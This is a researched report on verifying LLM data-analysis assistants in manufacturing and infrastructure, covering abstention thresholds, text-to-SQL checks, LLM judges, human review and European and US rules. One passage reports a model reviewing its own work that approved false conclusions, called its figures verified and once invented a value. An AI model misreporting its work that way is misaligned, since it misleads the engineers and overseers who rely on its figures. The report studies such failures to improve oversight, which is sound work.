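The 60 wrong answers that remain in the example are probably not a random sample of the original 200. The check might stop every invented station name but let through every answer based on a frozen sensor. A plant should therefore measure risk separately for answers that report no problem, since most of the remaining errors could be among them.

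Better models make fewer errors, so correct answers make up a larger share of what the same check stops. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports that no model earned an A on the company's data-analysis exam until July 2026, and that by November four models passed all 43 items. If the assistant in the example improved to 950 right answers out of 1,000, the same check would stop 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones. It would lower risk from 5% to 1.7%, but 73% of refusals would block a correct answer, up from 36% before the improvement. A site that upgrades its model should therefore test its checks again.

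### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Many checks produce a score, such as the share of sampled queries that agree, so someone has to decide how low a score is too low. Conformal abstention sets this threshold from questions with known answers:

1. Collect questions like the ones users ask, and label the assistant's answer to each as right or wrong.
2. Record the confidence score for each answer.
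3. Find the lowest threshold at which (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the target error rate. Here *n* is the number of labelled questions, and *w* is how many of them the assistant would answer wrongly at that threshold.
4. From then on, decline any question that scores below the threshold.

With 99 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers. The added 1 allows for the next question, which might also get a wrong answer. A target of 1% needs at least 99 labelled questions, and with exactly 99 the threshold can let through no wrong answers.

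The bound holds on average for new questions drawn in the same way as the labelled ones. If the plant starts making a new product and people ask different questions, the bound may no longer hold.

In this version, the target is also a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. The 60 wrong answers in the example are 6% of the 1,000 questions, so they would meet a 7% target even though 7.7% of the answers given were wrong. Other methods, such as those in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), limit the error rate among the answers given.

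The method also depends on correct labels, and Liu and colleagues found that the usual labels for text-to-SQL are unreliable. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate by comparing answers with the benchmark's reference queries on one database per topic. For the two models whose answers experts reviewed, the error rate on held-out questions was just under 10% when measured against the reference queries, but the experts put it at 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other.

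A stricter test, which compared the same answers on many databases, still got the error rates wrong. It gave about 13% for the first model, which was too low, and about 20% for the second, which was too high.

Faulty reference queries account for part of the distortion. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions had one, with an error range of 12% to 23%. One reference query searched for a student named "timmothy ward" and returned nothing because the database stores the name with capital letters, so a model that returned the student's phone number was marked wrong. Another sorted fuel economy as text and returned a Citroën as the most economical car, when sorting by number gives a Mazda. A model that made either mistake would be marked right.

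The two experts who audited the reference queries work in the researchers' own laboratory and knew the hypothesis, which could have influenced their judgement. The benchmark is public and unrelated to factories, but a plant that labels answers by comparing them with its old report queries also risks mislabelling them if those queries are wrong. Someone who knows the measure should therefore calculate at least a sample of the answers by hand.

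### When a definition changes

A query that was right last year can become wrong when the plant changes a definition, and the figure it returns may not reveal the error. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with sales data in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*. Suppose a customer pays $100 in January and gets $20 back in February. January's sales are $100 if the refund is counted in February, but $80 if it is counted against the original sale. If there are no refunds, both definitions give the same figure.

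The definition of first-pass yield could change in the same way. If the quality department decides to exclude trial parts, the old query will still return the right yield until the first week with trial parts.

In a pilot published in October 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of old and new definitions. In four pairs, the measure itself did not change. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B, wrote a query for each version. The researchers tested the old query against both definitions and the new query against the new one. This gave 144 combinations, which they call cells, and they ran each on 374 small artificial databases.

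In 104 of the 144 cells, the query broke the definition on at least one database. It followed the definition on every database in 33 cells, and seven cells remained unresolved. In 43 of the 104 faulty cells, the query still returned the right value on the current data, so checking its result against the current correct figure would have missed the fault.

Changes in definition explain only some of the errors. In 62 of the 104 cells, the query broke the definition the model had been given when writing it. The most common defect appeared when there were no refunds to subtract. The refund total was then missing instead of zero, so the subtraction also produced a missing value, which the query turned into sales of zero.

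The researchers compared several ways of finding the faulty queries. One used eight test databases, chosen so that each part of a definition would affect the result. Another used an LLM judge, a model that reads the request, the definition and the query and decides whether the query is correct. Coverage and risk in the table are calculated from the published counts, treating each of the 137 resolved cells as an answer that the check could stop.

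| Check | Faulty queries stopped (of 104) | Correct queries stopped (of 33) | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| Right value on current data | 61 | 0 | 55% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge, original prompt | 103 | 29 | 4% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b as judge, revised prompt | 68 | 1 | 50% | 53% |
| Eight test databases | 101 | 0 | 26% | 8% |

With the original prompt, both judges rejected nearly every query. Gemma rejected all 104 faulty queries but also 32 of the 33 correct ones, so it would have looked perfect to a plant that measured only the share of errors caught.

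The revised prompt for gpt-oss-20b told the model to reject a query only if it could give a concrete counterexample, and also showed it the query's result on current data. This made the model far less strict, but it then accepted 36 faulty queries. Gemma's revised prompt asked for a counterexample but didn't show the result, and Gemma still rejected 25 correct queries. Stronger models might be better judges, but Zhu and colleagues tested only these two small ones.

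The test databases did best, and each rejection came with an example that anyone could rerun. They rejected no correct queries, but this is partly because the researchers used the same kind of test to decide which queries were correct. In a larger follow-up with 32 new pairs of definitions, 144 of 192 cells broke the definition, and 63 of those looked right on current data. Eight test databases caught 137 of the 144 and rejected none of the 36 correct queries.

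These tests require a version of the approved definition that software can run. A plant that has one can calculate the measure directly from it, as Zhu and colleagues recommend when the definition fully covers the request. The tests are most useful for saved reports and old queries that don't go through a semantic layer. Each test record stores the request, the version of the definition, the query, the data, and the expected and actual values. With similar records for its reports, a plant could find every report that used a definition it later changed.

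### Asking a model to review its own answer

A simpler option is to give the model its own answer and ask it to check the figures. KDnuggets did this with the shipping analysis. It gave the model the same file in a new session and told it to verify every number because the answer was going to executives.

The original answer contained three errors: it gave the wrong number of orders, reported the false trend, and put the average delivery time at 2.6 days by counting from shipping. Customers had waited an average of 6.09 days after ordering.

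The review corrected the 50 orders to 40 and the 28 pending orders to 18, then approved the other two conclusions, even though it had just counted the 18 undelivered orders that explained the false trend. The only other change in the corrected reply was that it now described its main figures as verified.

A second review, of data on Olympic athletes, made the answer worse. In a session that had not run any code, it replaced a correct average height with an invented one and concluded that taller athletes were more likely to win medals, which the data did not support.

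The test covered three small files and only a few runs, so it doesn't show how often reviews fail. The article's title says the model "made the same mistakes every time", but without time pressure, GPT-5.6 Luna identified the false trend unprompted.

KDnuggets still recommends a second pass to check arithmetic. The review of the athletes' data shows that the program that calls the model should make sure the model actually runs the calculation. For the other errors, someone has to compare the question with the columns in the query and ask which records are missing.

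### Rules for the evidence behind a diagnosis

Software can restrict the evidence a model may use to reach an answer, instead of judging the finished answer. In *Agentic4PDM*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) built such a system to diagnose bearings and motors from short stretches of sensor data. LLM agents investigate the signal, and an ordinary program called the host enforces the rules.

The host first retrieves one labelled example of each possible condition, such as a healthy bearing or a particular fault. Two agents compare the new signal with these examples and list the plausible conditions. Another agent, the judge, then investigates in rounds:

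1. The judge names the properties of the signal that are still unclear, such as how regularly a spike repeats.
2. The host offers tools that measure those properties.
3. The judge commits to a set of tools before it sees any results, and it cannot measure the same property again in a later round. This stops it from repeating a test until it gets the answer it prefers.
4. The host tests each tool on the labelled examples. If the tool identifies all of them correctly, its result on the new signal counts as "corroborative" and can support a diagnosis. Otherwise the result is only "advisory", and the judge should not use it alone to overturn another result.

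The host accepts a diagnosis if the condition was on the list before the measurements began and the judge completed at least one round. If no proposal meets both requirements within the allowed number of steps, the system still reports one but marks it "not admitted" so that someone will review it. The host also records every measurement and the role it assigned to each result.

These final conditions are weaker than the rules for evidence. The host can admit a diagnosis that rests entirely on advisory results, because the conditions don't require any corroborative result to support it. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the "not admitted" mark is not an estimate of accuracy.

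The agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model from 2026. On 330 samples from a customer's bearing production line, 74.55% of the diagnoses were correct. The macro-F1 score was 73.95%, more than 12 points above the best alternative the researchers tested. This score gives each condition equal weight and penalises missed cases and false alarms. Because the system always names a condition, its coverage is 100% and its risk on these samples is about 25%. A plant that withheld the diagnoses marked "not admitted" would have lower coverage and would need to measure the risk of the remaining diagnoses.

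The rules for requesting measurements and weighing their results seem to help. On one public set of bearing data, accuracy was 47.2% with the full system and 36.3% without these rules. On a second bearing dataset, corroborative results were right 82% of the time and advisory ones 65%. For motors, the figures were 56% and 34%.

On the first bearing dataset, however, both kinds of result were right about 48% of the time, yet removing only the rules for weighing evidence still lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. So the labels may have helped for a reason other than identifying the more reliable results.

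Each diagnosis took about 27 minutes and cost an estimated 10 cents in model use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the system for difficult cases that someone chooses to investigate, not for continuous monitoring.

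## Human review and the rules for regulated plants

Automatic checks let some wrong answers through, so most plans for these assistants have a person review each answer before anyone acts on it, on the reasoning that an engineer who knows the plant will notice mistakes. This review makes the assistant safe only if the engineer can see the query and the data, has the knowledge and time to judge them, and doesn't trust an answer just because it is well written.

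### Why reviewers miss wrong answers

A reviewer who sees only the summary can check only whether it sounds plausible, and silent errors usually do. Checking the records or the query may not reveal the error either. The Boeing inspector who gave the final approval for the rivet work found a signature for every recorded step, but nobody had recorded the opening of the door plug. A planner who reads the query for the pump's average vibration will find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is in the sensor.

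Many people use these assistants because they can't write SQL, so they can't check the queries the assistants write. A database specialist could spot the careless join that turned a 90% yield into 78.3%, but might not know whether the plant's official yield counts reworked units. The quality engineer knows that definition but may not recognise the faulty join.

Some errors show up only when many answers are compared. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug manufacturer that used an AI tool to classify the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures or expected results). Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A periodic review then compared a few months of classifications by site and showed that the tool had always rated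 one site's deviations as medium or low.

The model was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the model didn't find words such as "sterile", it scored the deviation as low or medium, although some deviations should have been scored high. The tool classified text rather than querying a database, but its reviewers had the same difficulty as an engineer who is wrongly told that there is no problem. We can't tell from one consultant's account how often this happens.

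Time also limits human review. Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions a day and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking every answer would take 20 hours a day, the work of two and a half full-time people. If a check takes as long as writing the query by hand, the assistant saves no time.

Even a reviewer with the skill and time to check a machine's output may accept it without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. A good track record can encourage it. In the earlier example of automatic checks, 7.7% of the answers that reached users were wrong, so a reviewer would find an error about once in 13 answers. With a better model, the share fell to 1.7%, or about one in 59. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong for weeks may well decide that checking is a waste of time.

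Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that an operator can watch the process they are carrying out, but a reviewer sees only a finished text, with no reliable trace of how the model produced it.

### How much a review is worth

The value of a review depends on how many wrong answers the reviewer catches. In the earlier example, 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones passed the automatic checks. Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of the right answers.

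| Wrong answers the reviewer catches | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the reviewer approves everything | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Half | 30 | 684 | 4.2% |
| 90% | 6 | 684 | 0.9% |

Plants seldom know which row applies to them. Bhetwal and colleagues concluded from their tests on synthetic drug-manufacturing data that human review remains necessary. Their experiment shows how many errors could reach a reviewer, but because no people took part, it doesn't show how many the reviewer would stop.

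A plant could measure how well reviewers catch errors by mixing answers with known errors into the real ones. Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can detect specific failures, such as an unsupported cause in a deviation report or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. For the bonding station, the errors could include a search for BOND-1, a yield based on 115 units instead of 100, and the claim that a cool oven caused the voids. If half the reviewers saw only the summary and the other half also saw the filters and the row count, the test would show whether the extra information helps.

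A short test gives little evidence of how often a reviewer misses errors. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of such errors (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence, the reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59. The planted errors should also resemble those that get past the automatic checks, which are likely to be the hardest to see.

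### Making review feasible

A reviewer who can't read SQL can still check a plain description of what the assistant did. Under a yield for the bonding station, the screen might show these invented details:

```text
Measure:        first-pass yield, official definition
Station:        S4 (bonding)
Period:         Mon 23 Nov 06:00 to Mon 30 Nov 06:00
Left out:       trial units, cancelled orders
Units counted:  100 (production order: 100)
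Missing data:   Sunday night's laboratory results, due 12:00
```

A quality engineer could notice the wrong station, the wrong week, or a count that doesn't match the order. The missing laboratory results would be a reason to hold the lot. But the engineer couldn't tell from the display that inspectors had logged bonding defects at the testing station, because everything on it would be correct.

Read-only access prevents the assistant from altering the records it reads. Bhetwal and colleagues gave their models a read-only database account limited to the seven tables in the test. Even with this protection, someone who believes a wrong answer can still enter a wrong record.

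Logs let a plant reconstruct what happened. The same researchers recorded the time, user, SQL, row count and validation result of every query attempt. With such a log, a plant could list every query that returned no rows. It would also need to store the summaries people received to check which ones described an empty result incorrectly.

Sampled audits can find patterns that individual reviews miss, as the comparison between sites did at Bhandari's client. Someone could recalculate 30 of the assistant's answers by hand each month. If 5% of all answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of containing at least one error. The sample should include plenty of all-clears, since users rarely complain about those. Bhandari's client also now requires a formal change request and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

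Checking an AI answer against a second source matters most before a release, a shutdown or a decision to postpone a repair. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partners, suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses. A technician with a handheld meter would have found the pump vibrating at 5.7 mm/s while the historian still showed 2.1 mm/s.

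Someone has to be responsible for the decision. A name in the record shows who approved an answer, but not whether that person checked it.

The evidence for these practices is uneven:

| Practice | Evidence or status |
|---|---|
| Showing how the assistant reached the answer | Mercedes-Benz shows the SQL and GE Vernova's assistant shows the retrieved graph, but neither company's published account reports whether users catch more errors |
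| Read-only access | Bhetwal and colleagues built it into a prototype, and GE Vernova uses it at two power plants |
| Logs | Bhetwal and colleagues built them, and CISA recommends them |
| Audits across many answers | One exposed the misclassified deviations in Bhandari's account |
| A second source | CISA recommends it, without test results |
| Named responsibility | Drug regulators expect it, but the expectation is not evidence that it reduces errors |

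### Rules for medicine manufacturing

The strictest text is *Annex 22*, a six-page draft on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, opened it for comment in July 2025. It covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

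The draft accepts only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and LLMs, and states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications." For non-critical work, a qualified person must be responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose.

The same query could be critical or non-critical, depending on how the answer is used. Asking which cleaning cycles failed last month may be non-critical if an engineer is planning a training session, but it is critical if the answer decides whether a batch can go through the equipment.

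A model that always gives the same answer to the same question can still be wrong, for example by searching for BOND-1 every time. Drapeau argues that random variation is only part of the problem with LLMs. A manufacturer often can't inspect the training data to find out whether a model has already seen the test questions. It may also be unable to tell when a vendor changes the model, and the model's confidence may have little to do with whether it is right.

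The draft also requires checks on human review when a plant has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision with the model's help. The plant must describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and performance, and keep records. For critical processes, this may mean reviewing every output. These clauses apply to the kinds of model the draft allows, but it suggests that plants also consider its principles for non-critical LLM use.

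Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people who do the work now. If a plant hasn't measured how often its analysts miscalculate first-pass yield, it has no baseline to compare the assistant with.

The final text may not keep the exclusion. According to Bhandari, the draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, with a final text expected by the end of the year. The European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop the agency held on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on allowing generative AI under safeguards. The agency asked experts how reliably safeguards can stop fabricated data, what human oversight is still necessary, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI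 whatever the safeguards.

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), issued jointly with the FDA in January, already sets out ten broader principles, which also cover AI that analyses evidence in manufacturing. They call for a clearly defined use, oversight in proportion to the risk, and traceable records of data sources and processing. Performance tests should cover the complete system, including how people work with the AI, so testing only an assistant's SQL would not be enough. The principles set no error limits and don't rule out LLMs.

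The FDA was more specific in its warning letter to Purolea, the homeopathic drug maker whose AI agents wrote its production documents. If the firm resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent that helps with GMP work. The letter binds only Purolea, but it is based on regulations that apply to other drug makers. It includes no instructions for detecting wrong answers.

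### Guidance for power plants and other infrastructure

CISA's guidance, which is not legally binding, is for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It covers operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. CISA wrote it with other organizations, including agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

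Because LLMs can fabricate plausible data, the guidance states that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It doesn't exclude LLMs from plants, but places their typical uses in business networks, where they work on data sent out from the control network. The assistant therefore needs no permanent connection into the control system.

The agencies also warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skills they need when it fails. A site should therefore make sure its staff can still work without the assistant, and set a level of performance below which it returns to non-AI systems. When AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest sending those recommendations through the site's existing process for approving changes.

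Operators should also know how often to expect false alarms and missed faults, and compare the false alarms with the number of real faults.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, these duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. Most plant analytics assistants would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

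Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws that require an outside assessment. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure and employment, unless the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

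The test for high-risk AI in infrastructure is narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the category covers systems intended as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and functions that only inform people or optimise operations don't count. GE Vernova's read-only assistant for gas power plants would therefore probably not be high-risk.

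However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that a system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody meant it to have a safety function. An assistant that only reports a bearing's condition seems to fall outside this definition, but the case is less clear if the plant relies on the assistant's answer to decide whether a turbine can keep running.

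| Use of the assistant | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Reporting yields and overdue work orders at a car-parts factory | Not high-risk |
| Explaining alarms to engineers at a power plant, with read-only access | Not high-risk under the draft guidelines |
| Deciding when a waterworks must shut down a pump to prevent an accident | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Ranking operators by their defects to evaluate their work | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 |

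In the last case, an ordinary quality question can change the assistant's status. Employment is a listed area, and Cuatrecasas notes that the exception for uses without significant risk doesn't cover systems that profile people. A plant could avoid the problem by letting the assistant group defects by station but not by employee.

The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, originally 2 August 2026. For AI in products under the first group of product laws in the Act's Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

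Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to the second group, to which most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028. This change affects an AI safety function built into a press or a robot more than an assistant that reads the plant's database.

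The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Simmons & Simmons expects most AI uses in the life of a medicine to fall outside the high-risk requirements (*The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles*, 2026). Many AI data assistants that fall outside them would still be unsuitable for critical GMP decisions at a drug plant if regulators adopted Annex 22 unchanged.

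### Exclusion or supervised use

Supporters of exclusion can cite the evidence on silent errors. If a wrong answer looks the same as a right one and nobody has measured how many errors the reviewer catches, the reviewer's signature adds little assurance. Inspectors can also check compliance with a ban more easily than they can check how carefully someone reviewed an answer.

Many commenters on Annex 22 disagree. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they want rules based on how critical the use is and what controls surround it, rather than a blanket ban on a technology. Drapeau says that the drug industry already depends on people who reach different conclusions from the same information. It manages those differences with training, procedures and tests, so he proposes a test to qualify a particular person to use a particular version of an assistant for a particular task.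 The plant would have to reassess that qualification if the vendor updated the model.

The comparison with people is limited because colleagues learn whose figures to double-check, while an update can change which errors an assistant makes. But Drapeau's proposal at least tests whether the reviewer catches those errors. A ban on critical uses would leave the review of the remaining non-critical work untested.

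Software vendors don't agree on a clear boundary either. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Limits of AI In Manufacturing*, from the MES software vendor Sepasoft, advises against using LLMs as guidance on anything critical to safety, quality or compliance. Taken literally, that would rule out many of the questions a quality engineer asks. But the paper also accepts recommendations from AI agents in those areas if a person approves them.

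Excluding AI assistants also has a drawback, because people still have to make the decision. Bhetwal and colleagues write that process engineers and quality specialists often depend on IT tickets or scheduled reports, which can arrive days after the decision they were meant to inform. Without an answer, people may rely on memory or an old dashboard, or paste data into a chatbot that the plant hasn't approved.

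The value of waiting for an analyst depends on how fast faults develop. In the invented cost example, the assistant missed one of five real faults a month. If staff instead waited three days for an analyst who found all five, and one of the machines failed during the wait, the delay would cost as much as the assistant's error. Waiting would cost almost nothing if the faults took months to develop, but if they took hours, several machines might fail before the analyst replied.

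There is a strong case for excluding AI assistants from decisions to release a batch of medicine, because the batch can usually wait for a validated report, while a wrong release can harm patients and is hard to undo. Supervised use is more reasonable when a production line has stopped, since every hour of downtime is expensive and a technician who follows a wrong suggestion will often find out soon after opening the machine.

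Between these cases, a plant could let the assistant add checks but not remove them. If it suggests inspecting a healthy pump, the inspection costs about $2,000 and exposes the error. If it reports that a pump is healthy, the scheduled inspection should go ahead unless a second source supports postponing it. This rule doesn't protect machines that nobody had planned to inspect, because a false all-clear can still stop an engineer from inspecting them.
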